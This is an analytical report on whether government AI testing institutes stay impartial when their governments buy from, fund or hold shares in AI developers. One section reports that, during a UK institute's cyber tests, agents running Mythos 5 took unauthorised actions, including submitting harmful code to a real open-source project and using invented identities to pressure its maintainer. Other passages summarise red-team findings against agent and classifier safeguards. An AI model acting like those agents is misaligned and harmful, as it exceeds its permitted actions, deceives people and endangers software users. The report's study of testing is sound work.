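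It is unclear whether outsiders will be able to check the work. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that GSA did not respond when a reporter asked what the scoring would look like and whether it would publish the assessments. The article also describes a contract clause, drafted separately by GSA, that would entitle the government to test suppliers' systems for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chose. Such a clause would give a buyer firmer access than the institute has under its voluntary arrangements. But the listed subjects reflect this buyer's priorities, and a foreign government might rank them very differently.

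### What does a buyer want from a test?

A government that buys a model has good reason to test it strictly, because the government suffers the damage if the model invents a fact in an intelligence summary or lets an intruder into a military network. A Pentagon task force set up in mid-2023 studied generative AI for almost 18 months before largely approving it, with extensive technical safeguards. Breaking Defense also reports that the Marine Corps told its people to distrust every output and verify it before use. Officials this cautious would probably welcome a demanding public evaluation, which would at least save them some work.

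A buyer is strict about its own uses. A ministry that wants a chatbot to summarise case files needs to know whether the summaries are accurate, but it has no particular reason to check whether the public version would help someone make anthrax. The buyer may not be using the public version at all. Anthropic offers the government separate "Claude Gov" models, and Altman told his staff that the Pentagon was willing to let OpenAI build its own layers of safeguards around the models it supplied. A government could test such a product thoroughly and learn little about the version sold in other countries.

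Military buyers may want some of the capabilities that worry the institutes. An agency that uses a model in cyber operations would welcome a finding that the model is good at discovering software flaws. It might also want to keep that finding secret, so that adversaries don't fix the flaws or use the same model against American systems. The government would then have tested the model strictly, but a state relying on its tests would learn nothing from the result. This could happen more often as the institutes do more work for national security customers, even if no developer asks for it.

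Buyers also dislike findings that discredit a purchase they have already announced. Mathews (2025) noted in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* that the award to xAI became public shortly after the company's chatbot had praised Hitler. On the same day, xAI announced that GSA had added the company to its schedule, the list of suppliers from which agencies can buy. The conspicuous failure of the chatbot's safeguards prevented neither step. Officials may have considered it irrelevant to the prototypes they were ordering, and they had probably settled the terms earlier. Even so, the episode shows that a buyer can give little weight to a failure that a safety tester would take very seriously.

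### The Pentagon's own test office

The Pentagon faced the same problem with weapons. Until the 1980s the armed services largely ran and reported the tests of equipment they were developing, and members of Congress suspected them of testing it too leniently. In 1983 Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the appointment. The director has no responsibility for developing weapons, answers to the defence secretary and reports to Congress every year. The Pentagon cannot begin full-rate production of a major weapon until Congress has received the director's report on whether the weapon works under realistic combat conditions.

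The office has often reported findings the services did not want. It repeatedly warned that the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship that the Navy wanted in large numbers, was unlikely to survive high-intensity combat. Year after year, it also listed hundreds of unresolved deficiencies in the F-35 fighter, the most expensive weapons programme in American history. The same secretary was ultimately responsible for the tester and for these purchases, so honest testing is possible even when the tester and the buyer answer to the same person.

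Two features of the arrangement probably helped. Congress received the reports directly, which made unwelcome results hard to suppress, and an adverse report did not automatically stop a programme. The Pentagon kept buying both the ship and the aircraft, so the services could tolerate the criticism. A tester whose findings blocked purchases might have come under much more pressure.

The office's independence did not protect its budget. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered it cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff, saying that much of its work was redundant or not required by law. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. A smaller office can examine fewer programmes and look less closely at each, though the cut alone does not prove that Hegseth wanted gentler tests. He could not abolish the post because Congress had put it into law, a protection the US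 institute lacks.

The comparison with AI has limits because the institutes are in a weaker position than the test office. The test office examines products that the Pentagon is paying to develop, and it can require realistic trials before full production. The institutes depend on developers for access to commercial products that exist whether or not a government buys them.

### Do regulators go easier on government contractors?

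Several researchers have asked whether American regulators of workplace safety, tax, wages and pollution treat a company differently when another part of the government is its customer. Unlike the AI institutes, these regulators can impose penalties, but the basic situation is similar.

The study closest to the Pentagon's AI contracts suggests that oversight varies with the type of contract. *Unraveling the Impact of Distributed Government Authority* (Abdurakhmonov, Yu and Shi, 2026) compared Pentagon contracts with the discretionary oversight of contractors by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency. Companies with fixed-price contracts received less oversight, while those with cost-plus contracts, under which the government reimburses expenses and adds a profit, received more. The researchers' explanation is that a fixed budget and careful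 vetting before the award reassure OSHA, whereas open-ended reimbursement makes it suspect that the contractor will take advantage.

The official notices describe the OpenAI and Anthropic awards as "fixed amount" agreements, so this finding suggests lighter scrutiny, though the reasoning behind it fits them less well. Both awards are "other transaction agreements", which Congress exempted from much of ordinary procurement law so that the Pentagon could work with companies that avoid its usual contracts. A safety agency could therefore rely less on the vetting that came before them. The effect that Abdurakhmonov and colleagues describe comes from trust in another agency's checks and doesn't require anyone to pressure the inspectors. An AI institute could likewise test less strictly if it assumed that the Pentagon had already examined a model.

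In tax enforcement, companies that sell more to the government seem to face more scrutiny. In *Targets of Convenience?*, Gillette, Polk and Stinson studied companies with at least two federal contracts. They used contract data from 2013 onwards, covering 3,222 to 3,612 company-years depending on the measure. They estimated tax scrutiny from the companies' accounts, using measures such as how much each company wrote about the Internal Revenue Service and how many of its disputed tax claims ended in a settlement instead of lapsing without an audit. Companies with the largest contracts faced more scrutiny, even after allowing for company size and opportunities to avoid tax. So did companies that earned a larger share of their revenue from the government. One possible reason is that contractors are easier to audit, since those that want to keep the government as a customer are likely to cooperate.

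This is evidence against the view that selling to the government protects a company. But when Gillette and colleagues ran parallel tests for other regulators, the associations were mostly in the opposite direction, and they concluded that the tax authority may be unusual. Their explanation also assumes a vulnerable contractor, which does not describe a frontier developer well. A company that gets 0.3% of its revenue from a contract has little reason to be accommodating to keep it.

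Fewer recorded violations can mean better behaviour or softer enforcement. Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz, in *Government Contracting and Wage Compliance*, matched federal contracts awarded between 2000 and 2020 with the Labor Department's records of unpaid wages. Contractors had fewer violations and paid lower penalties. Chircop and colleagues attribute this to better behaviour, since contractors must open their records to government auditors. They also find that contractors had to correct their published accounts less often, a sign that their internal controls had improved. This makes their interpretation plausible, though lenient inspectors would produce similar penalty records.

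Raw citation counts don't settle the question either. GAO looked at 192 companies with Pentagon contracts and found that safety agencies had inspected 106 of them over five years and cited 83, or 78% of those inspected. The agencies do cite defence contractors, but without a comparable group of non-contractors, nobody can tell whether 78% is high or low.

The evidence on how buyers respond to misconduct is somewhat clearer. Chircop and colleagues cite earlier research by Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, who found that the government cut its purchases from a company by around 15% after a fraud investigation, even when the case ended in a settlement. The Center for American Progress Action, a left-leaning advocacy group, cites a GAO finding that the Labor Department barred violators from new contracts in only 2% of the cases where it found lawbreaking on federal service contracts, though exclusion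 is an extreme penalty and the right rate is debatable. Together, the figures suggest that the government buys less from a supplier that has misbehaved but rarely stops buying from it altogether.

The clearest evidence of favourable treatment concerns political connections. Once the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has begun an enforcement action against a contractor that operates a federal facility, its policy is to treat the contractor like any other private party. *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* examines whether the agency treats companies alike in practice, by comparing companies whose favoured candidates narrowly won elections with those whose candidates narrowly lost. The outcome of a close election is largely a matter of luck, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. They released similar amounts of regulated pollution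 and the agency investigated them equally often, but the companies whose candidates won faced less enforcement and smaller penalties. The difference was greater when the politician could influence the regulator's officials.

The study is about campaign donations, so it does not show that contracts have the same effect, but it fits the view that power over the tester matters more than the size of a contract. The agency's investigators did their work as usual, and the leniency came afterwards, when officials decided what to do about the results. This suggests that an AI institute that favoured a developer might still run a full set of tests, then publish a mild summary or no report at all.

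A similar study of the AI institutes would be hard to carry out. The Pentagon gave four leading American developers contracts with the same ceiling within about a month, which leaves almost no comparable company outside the group. Researchers could compare how strictly Anthropic was tested before and after it lost its contracts in February 2026, but its relations with the administration had changed in so many other ways by then that the effect of the contracts would be almost impossible to isolate.

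## What do the UK and US memoranda with developers promise?

The memoranda governments sign with developers are much looser than contracts and commit nobody to spend money. They matter for impartiality because they cover testing, among other subjects. Britain signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025 and published all three. The UK institute has a separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind. The US institute made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, later renegotiated them, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The texts of the US agreements do not appear to be public.

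| Agreement | Signatories | Developer offers | Government offers | Binding? | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–Anthropic, February 2025 | Peter Kyle, technology secretary; Dario Amodei, chief executive | Research with the institute; data on how people use its models | Joint work on public services; talks on infrastructure | No | Public |
| UK–OpenAI, July 2025 | Peter Kyle; Sam Altman, chief executive | Information for the institute; possible role in new data centres | Joint work on uses across government; help with infrastructure | No | Public |
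| UK–Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Liz Kendall, technology secretary; Demis Hassabis, chief executive | Priority access for the institute; engineers; scientific tools | Joint work on public services; support for automated laboratories | No | Public |
| UK institute–Google DeepMind research, December 2025 | Not named | Models, data and ideas | Data, ideas and researchers' time | Not stated | Announcements only |
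| US–OpenAI and US–Anthropic, August 2024 | Not named | Access before and after release | Feedback on safety | Described as voluntary | Press releases only |
| US–Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Not named | Access before and after release | Information that helps to improve products | Not stated | Press releases only |

### What Britain and the developers offered each other

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) covers public services and security research in successive paragraphs. Anthropic and the government would explore how AI tools could improve people's online access to government services. Anthropic would also continue its research with the institute into the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The stated reason for reducing those risks is "to enable the significant AI opportunities", so the memorandum treats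 the institute's work as a step towards AI adoption.

Less than a year later, the government chose Anthropic to build its GOV.UK assistant. Anthropic says the project "builds on" the memorandum, though this does not prove that Anthropic was chosen because of it.

The OpenAI memorandum, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), is mostly about adopting AI and building infrastructure for it. The two sides would look for uses of advanced models throughout government and business, including in justice, defence and education. OpenAI might take part in AI Growth Zones, areas where the government wants data centres built quickly. Cooperation with the institute comes last and is tentative. It "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information and joint work on safeguards. The published text omits the signatories' names, which OpenAI (2025)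 gave in its announcement.

The government was already using OpenAI's technology when it signed the memorandum. DSIT's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, the accompanying press release, mentions that GPT-4o powered Consult, a tool that sorts the public's responses to government consultations. OpenAI was also to expand its UK office, so the announcement combined jobs, public services and security research.

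Google DeepMind made the most specific promise to the institute. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company will give testers "priority technical access to its frontier models". It will also share information on signs of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and emerging security risks. The memorandum does not define "priority", which could mean access before the public, other governments or other researchers.

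The government formally concedes little in any of these documents. A developer mainly gains early contact with officials who may later become customers, and the credibility of a minister's signature.

### Testing and adoption in one document

All three British memoranda cover both testing and commercial adoption. The Google DeepMind memorandum is the clearest example. Besides giving the institute priority access, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud "will explore a 'Gemini for Government' offer" for departments. Google DeepMind will also try to develop a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum.

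Kendall signed this memorandum on behalf of the Crown with Google LLC in California, and the institute is not a party to it. The same minister therefore promised to deepen the company's work with the testers and hoped to bring its products into schools and offices. She also had an interest in the wider relationship. The press release announcing the memorandum, DSIT (2025), credited a UK-US technology pact with helping to secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in a single month. An adverse finding about Gemini would have been awkward for the department, even if nobody there tried to change it.

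The memorandum contains clauses that protect rival bidders from favouritism in purchasing. Taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google DeepMind in competitions for contracts, and neither side intends to do anything that would create an organisational conflict of interest in a future procurement. The memorandum has no similar clause for testing, such as a rule barring officials who negotiate over Gemini from seeing or commenting on the institute's draft reports.

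Combining the two subjects could also help the testers. A developer that wants public-sector business has a reason to let the institute test its new models, because refusing would annoy ministers. But the government has promised that the memorandum will not affect competitions for contracts. If it keeps that promise, it cannot use the memorandum to reward a developer with contracts for cooperating with the institute.

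Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* raised a different worry about the OpenAI memorandum, that regulators who come to depend on the company's tools may be more inclined to favour it in policy decisions. The government's standard answer, included in its press releases, is that the memoranda are voluntary, are not legally binding and do not prejudice future purchases. Engadget also noted that ministers remained free to accept an offer from Anthropic. This is a fair answer to the charge that Britain has promised anyone a contract, but it does not address dependence, which can grow through everyday use whatever the documents say.

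Civil-society criticism of the Anthropic announcement focused instead on the institute's narrower remit, which the government had announced together with the memorandum and the institute's new name. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told Fortune (2025) that the government seemed no longer to treat bias and discrimination as a priority. He did not object to the memorandum itself, but his complaint bears on whether the choice of what to test is impartial. A government that is about to put a developer's models into public services has good reason to test whether they discriminate, but in February 2025 the government removed that subject from the institute's remit.

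### The terms that remain private

None of the British memoranda sets out the practical rules of a test, such as when the developer must provide a model, who sees the draft report and what the institute must keep secret. They also have no terms on publishing test results or on how either side can withdraw. The only related terms in the Google DeepMind memorandum are that it expires after 36 months and that both sides must follow data-privacy law.

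The rules for testing are probably in other documents. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) refers to the company's "respective agreements" with the two institutes, and The Indian Express mentions voluntary agreements under which the UK institute receives models before deployment. Each published memorandum also leaves intact any binding agreement between the parties, so a binding confidentiality agreement could exist alongside a non-binding memorandum. Foreign officials can read what British ministers hoped to achieve, but not the conditions under which British testers work.

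The institute's research memorandum with Google DeepMind is also known only from descriptions. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announces shared access to data and ideas, joint publications and joint research, initially on AI's effect on the economy and on ways to monitor a model's "chain of thought", the written reasoning it produces before it answers. The company's account, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), adds a third subject, models that harm people's wellbeing while following instructions correctly.

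Joint research gives the testers knowledge they could hardly get elsewhere. It also creates a familiarity threat, because a researcher may have to judge a model built by recent co-authors. The institute could reduce this threat by keeping staff who have written papers with Google DeepMind off tests of the company's models, but neither announcement mentions such a rule.

The main source for the American agreements of 2024 is NIST's press release *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company's memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after release. In return, the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart and suggest safety improvements. The agreements allowed at least some publication, since a joint British and American report on o1, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*,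 came out that December.

The Trump administration renegotiated both agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the new versions reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI action plan. Neither version is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the changes affect what the institute may publish or little more than the wording of the preamble.

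The May 2026 announcement, which has since disappeared from the institute's website, described similar access to models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to MeriTalk, the institute had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. The stated aims included "voluntary product improvements" and a better understanding of international competition in AI. MeriTalk presents the xAI agreement as new, but the institute had an unpublished memorandum with the company from the Biden years. It is unclear whether the new agreement replaced the old one.

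The US institute's agreements appear to keep testing apart from purchasing, but the institute still has a role in supporting American industry. In 2025 NIST described its scientists as a group assembled "to protect American AI innovations". The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, made with Britain, also links testing and exports. Its aims include closer work between the two institutes, exchanges of staff and the promotion of both countries' AI exports. A state that relies on the institutes' tests should therefore be careful about treating a British result as independent confirmation of an American one.

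### Why a tester might hold back

To test a model well, an institute needs access to it before release, and to versions and internal tools that the public never sees. The developer can withhold any of these without breaking a law or an enforceable promise. If a harsh public report drives away customers or attracts regulators, the developer can give the institute less next time, perhaps by delivering the model two weeks later or leaving out the version without safeguards. It would not have to explain why. Testers who expect this have a reason to soften what they publish, even if the developer never complains.

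If the institute lost access altogether, it would be in the same position as most of its European neighbours. Politico surveyed officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic about Mythos. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told Politico he found it deeply concerning that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle such risks.

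Testers face less pressure if developers would also lose something by shutting them out. The best evidence that developers would lose something is from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic both described what government testers had found in their products.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws the US institute found in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The institute's team first thought other protections made the flaws harmless, but then found an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

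The UK institute worked with OpenAI from May to August 2025 on safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of its safeguards, models without some of their usual restrictions, and internal policy documents. It also switched off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts. The teams met about once a week, and the testers sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by correcting product settings, changing how it enforced its policies and retraining some of the filters that detect harmful requests.

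Anthropic let both institutes test several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop people from bypassing a model's safeguards. One attack the testers developed worked so broadly that Anthropic redesigned the underlying system instead of fixing a single flaw. The company and the testers were in daily contact at critical stages.

Developers probably could not replace this help easily. Both companies valued the institutes' combination of technical skill and national-security expertise, which few private testers can match. OpenAI also listed greater adoption of AI among the results, so it sees a commercial benefit. It may see a political benefit too. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for a stronger US institute to lead the testing of the most advanced systems under a single national regime, and a developer that prefers this to a collection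 of state rules has reason to want the institute to succeed.

Given these benefits, developers are unlikely to welcome a lazy test, since a tester who misses a flaw is of no use to them. But nearly all of the technical benefit comes from what the institutes report privately. OpenAI would have fixed ChatGPT Agent just as quickly if the public had never heard of the problem. The companies therefore have a much stronger interest in thorough testing than in frank publication.

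The publication of the 2025 findings fits this distinction. The companies released the details themselves, after they had dealt with many of the problems. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a short notice that directs readers to the companies' accounts. Even the institute's conclusion that its work with OpenAI had left the safeguards "substantially strengthened" appeared in OpenAI's post. That conclusion may well be right, but the institute was partly assessing its own advice.

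Developers also have less to gain from a finding that a model is dangerously capable than from a finding that a safeguard is broken. Engineers can often repair a safeguard in days, but a model's skill at hacking is much harder to remove. News of that skill may also prompt a government to restrict sales, as the United States did in June 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

Close relationships between testers and developers are also hard to judge from outside. Anthropic found that testers discovered more sophisticated weaknesses when they had deeper access to its systems, and developers are more likely to give such access to people they trust. The relationships that produce the most demanding tests may therefore also be those in which testers find it hardest to embarrass the company.

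### Did Anthropic retaliate over Mythos 5?

In the summer of 2026, the UK institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during its cyber tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of them. In one case an agent submitted harmful code to a genuine open-source project, then used invented identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. A few weeks after the report, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. This resembled the retaliation that the argument from voluntary access predicts, but Ticong (2026), who points out the sequence in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, offers no evidence that the report caused the decision.

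American policy is a more likely explanation. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House's September request to delay British testing came from its Office of the National Cyber Director and applied to the models that OpenAI and Anthropic launched on 22 September. A senior official said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A quarrel between Anthropic and the institute would not explain why the request also covered OpenAI. Anthropic had acknowledged the failures in the Mythos 5 tests, and in October it and the institute published a joint review of the incident, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Anthropic would be unlikely to publish a joint review with the institute if it wanted to punish it.

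This explanation has gaps too. Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, yet the institute tested it. The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, so if the policy covered every new model, it did not always keep them from British testers. Officials may have applied it more strictly as the month went on, or allowed sharing once they had finished their own review.

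The episode led to questions in Parliament about how secure the institute's access was. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that its "trusted relationships" allowed it to test models representing advances across the industry, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Astra supported his point. But trust between the institute and a developer is little help when the developer's own government objects. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

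The memoranda contained no commitments that Britain could enforce. Anthropic had promised only to continue its research collaboration with the institute, which it could do without handing over every new model. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* attributes Britain regaining access in October to lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister, and to talks with the US government. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

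## Which governments own, finance or promote AI developers?

Owning shares in a developer, subsidising it or promoting its exports gives a government a stronger reason to want it to succeed than signing a memorandum does. A government that owns shares makes money when the company's value rises. One that subsidises a developer through grants, loans or computing power usually gets no part of that gain, but it has spent public money and will look foolish if the company fails. Export promotion can cost very little, but ministers and trade officials put their own credibility behind a product when they recommend it to foreign buyers.

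The United States promotes its AI industry abroad but does not appear to own shares in any frontier developer. Britain, France, Canada and South Korea put public money into domestic AI companies, most of which train less capable models than the leading American companies do.

### What the US government owns

By late October 2026 the Trump administration had announced 43 deals involving shares in private companies or warrants, which the government may later exchange for shares, according to a Wall Street Journal count carried by Mint. Mint also cites an estimate from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that the deals had cost about $30 billion. The best known is with the chipmaker Intel, which sold the government a 9.9% stake for $8.9 billion in August 2025. The stake's value later rose as high as $61 billion, then fell to about $41 billion within weeks.

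The Commerce Department, which houses the US institute, holds the Intel shares. It has no seat on Intel's board and has agreed to vote with the directors on most matters, which largely removes the management-participation threat on GAO's list. The self-interest threat remains, but it hardly affects the institute, because Intel makes chips and does not train frontier models. In October 2026 the department announced equity deals worth $389 million with four more companies that it counts as part of the chip sector.

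None of the companies that Mint names is a frontier developer, and the reports about frontier developers describe only proposals. Of the 43 deals, 14 are in chips, at least 16 in minerals and other materials, and nine in quantum computing, leaving at most four in other industries. A large stake in OpenAI would be hard to overlook, since 5% of the company would be worth more than the government has spent on all 43.

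These investments still matter for the institute because they show how the administration buys shares. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations complained that the portfolio has many dealmakers but no chief investment officer. If the government bought into a developer in the same way, nobody would be clearly responsible for keeping its interests as a shareholder from influencing the testers.

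### OpenAI's offer of 5%

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing giving the Trump administration a 5% stake. The newspaper's sources described the talks as "early conversations", according to Ziady's *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*. OpenAI suggested that the other leading American developers also give up 5%. The shares would go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil wealth. The plan might need an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether the other companies supported it.

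Trump told reporters in June that he planned to talk with the heads of AI companies about giving the public a stake. In an interview with TIME, he left open whether the government would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, saying "I might".

OpenAI's funding round in March 2026 valued it at $852 billion, so a 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion. A 1% change in OpenAI's share price would change the stake's value by $426 million, over 40 times the US institute's annual budget of $10 million. The share prices of listed technology companies often move by 1% in a day.

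The testers would not personally gain from a higher price, but the officials who set their budget would also be responsible for a public asset. A critical report could easily reduce that asset's value by more than the institute costs in a decade. It is hard to say how likely such a loss is. Investors might ignore a finding that testers had bypassed a chatbot's safeguards, because testers have done so with every leading model. They would probably pay more attention if the finding could lead to restrictions on sales.

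Owning shares in an AI developer puts a different kind of pressure on a government's tests than taxing the company does, even if the tax interest is larger. The federal corporate tax rate is 21%, so the Treasury already has a greater claim on OpenAI's future taxable profits than a 5% shareholder would. Judged by the amount of money alone, the shareholding shouldn't corrupt the tests if taxation doesn't. But tax revenue from one company arrives slowly and is pooled with other revenue, while shares in a listed company have a published price. Newspapers would report the government's loss on the day an adverse finding came out, and ministers and officials tend to care about losses that are publicly linked to them.

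The direction of any bias would also depend on which companies the fund held. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI alone, it would gain from a mild report on OpenAI and perhaps from a harsh one on Anthropic. Equal stakes in all the leading American developers would remove most of the reason to favour one over another, but the government would still have an interest in the whole industry's reputation and in its lead over foreign competitors that the fund did not own.

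The talks took place in the same weeks that the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. Anthropic had only just persuaded officials to lift export controls on its most advanced models. Ziady does not report that anyone linked the shares to these decisions, but OpenAI was discussing a gift of shares worth tens of billions of dollars with an administration that was deciding when OpenAI could sell its newest product. A foreign official who saw the restrictions relaxed afterwards could not easily tell whether the model had proved safer than expected or the company had become more useful to the government.

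### The case for public stakes

Altman argues, according to the Financial Times, that a stake would let the public share in the profits from AI. In April 2026 OpenAI had already proposed a "public wealth fund" to give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth, including people who own no investments. If AI replaces much human work, income will move from employees to the owners of AI companies, and a government that taxes mainly wages will lose revenue just as more people need its help. Owning shares would offset some of the lost revenue. The argument could be sound even though OpenAI has an obvious interest in the proposal, which might soften public hostility to the industry.

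Ownership could also help with testing. Both institutes depend on developers' goodwill for access to models, and a government negotiating for shares could ask for a contractual right to test each model before release. Shares do not bring this right automatically. The Intel agreement, for example, gave the government no special rights to information.

A government can limit politicians' influence over companies by holding its shares through a fund. Norway's central bank manages the country's oil fund, which holds small stakes in thousands of companies, and ministers do not pick the shares. But the fund invests only outside Norway, so Norwegian regulators rarely supervise the companies it invests in. An American fund that held shares in OpenAI and Anthropic would have a stake in companies that another part of the same government tests. It would need stronger rules than Norway's, for instance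 a ban on contact between the fund's managers and the testing institute, and a fixed publication date for test reports that neither could change.

### Do regulators go easier on what governments own?

The closest evidence comes from US environmental regulators, who oversee public and private facilities that do the same work. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared the two in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016). They used records on more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act (2000 to 2011) and more than 4,200 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act (2010 to 2013).

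Public power plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Air Act and 20% more likely to commit a high-priority violation. Public water utilities had 14% more violations of health standards than private ones and were 29% more likely to break the rules on monitoring their water.

Regulators also punished the public facilities less often. Public power plants and hospitals that violated the Clean Air Act were only about 1% less likely than private violators to receive any punitive sanction, but 20% less likely to be fined. Public water utilities in violation were about 3% less likely than private ones to face formal enforcement.

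Konisky and Teodoro attribute this to public ownership. Residents pay the fines on a city's water utility, and the utility can't go out of business, so the threat of a fine deters its managers less. The managers also have political allies. A mayor who thinks an order is too expensive can appeal to the governor or state legislature, and may find that cheaper than complying.

Most of this would not apply to a 5% stake in OpenAI. The company's managers would still work for private investors, who would bear 95% of any loss. The managers would therefore fear a fine or a lost sale as much as before, so the 20% difference in fines is a poor guide to what would happen after a minority investment. The study also compared different facilities rather than following the same ones through a change of owner. Public utilities may differ from private ones in ways the researchers could not fully measure,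 such as the age of their pipes.

The argument about political allies applies better to AI developers. If the government owned shares in a developer, some officials in the administration would want the developer's value to rise, and the developer could complain to them about a harsh report. The AI case might be worse than the environmental one in one respect, because the owner and the tester would belong to the same administration if the federal government owned part of OpenAI. In the environmental study, most of the public facilities belonged to cities and other local bodies, while the regulators worked for the states or the federal government.

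The institutes cannot fine anyone, so the closest they can come to waiving a fine is keeping a finding private. That leaves no record for researchers to count.

### Other governments that fund developers

Several governments outside the United States both pay for AI development and run a body that is supposed to test the results.

| Country | Public money for AI developers | Testing body | Connection between them |
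|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £500 million fund for British AI companies | UK institute | The Cabinet Office oversees the institute and helps to govern the fund |
| France | The state investment bank, Bpifrance, owns shares in Mistral | INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security | The economy ministry's enterprise directorate helps to steer INESIA |
| Canada | Up to C$240 million for Cohere's computing power | Canadian AI Safety Institute | The industry ministry is responsible for both |
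| South Korea | Computing power and data for selected companies | Korean AI Safety Institute | The science ministry is responsible for both |

Britain's fund currently creates little conflict of interest for the UK institute, because the fund invests in British companies and the models that relying states want to know about come mainly from American ones. That could change if the fund helped a British company become a frontier developer. The institute would then test that company's models while the department above the institute had an interest in the company's success.

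France has the clearest case of ownership. The state bank Bpifrance has invested in Mistral, the country's leading developer, in several funding rounds since 2023. INESIA, founded in January 2025, brings together existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the national metrology laboratory. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat steers it together with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, whose main job is to help French industry grow. A harsh INESIA report on a Mistral model would therefore be unwelcome to both the directorate and Bpifrance.

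Canada relies on subsidy. In December 2024 its government promised Cohere, a Toronto developer that sells mainly to businesses, up to C$240 million towards computing power from a new Canadian data centre. That is nearly five times the five-year budget of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the same ministry had opened a month earlier with C$50 million. In August 2025 the government also signed a memorandum with Cohere on using its technology in the public service, so the company is now a partner and potential supplier as well.

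South Korea's government, by contrast, supports rival developers and drops the weaker ones. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to build national AI models and gave them access to computing power and data, with a review about every six months. In the first review, in January 2026, it eliminated two teams, including one led by Naver, the country's biggest internet company. The ministry evidently could publish bad news about a company it had backed. This may have been easier because three other teams remained and elimination was planned from the start. It would be much harder for the ministry to report that all the national models had dangerous weaknesses.

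Some Gulf states have invested in the American developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company founded in 2024, has bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. MGX has no authority over the British or American institute, so its shares threaten their impartiality less than even a smaller holding by the Commerce Department would. The shares could have an indirect effect if the American government, which wants Gulf money for its AI industry, became reluctant to embarrass companies in which Gulf rulers have invested. There are no reports that this has happened. The investments would also give the Emirates a conflict of interest if it relied on the institutes' findings, because an adverse finding that protected its public would reduce the value of its shares.

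### The American export programme

The US government already promotes exports by the major American AI developers, while government ownership of them is still only an idea. An executive order of July 2025 told the Commerce Department to promote the sale abroad of complete packages of American AI. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), companies form a consortium, led by an American company, that can supply five things: chips and other hardware, data systems, AI models, security, and applications for particular uses such as health care or farming. The model's owner must normally be at least 51% American, though a suitable American company can instead provide and support an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The commerce secretary then decides whether promoting the package is in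 the national interest.

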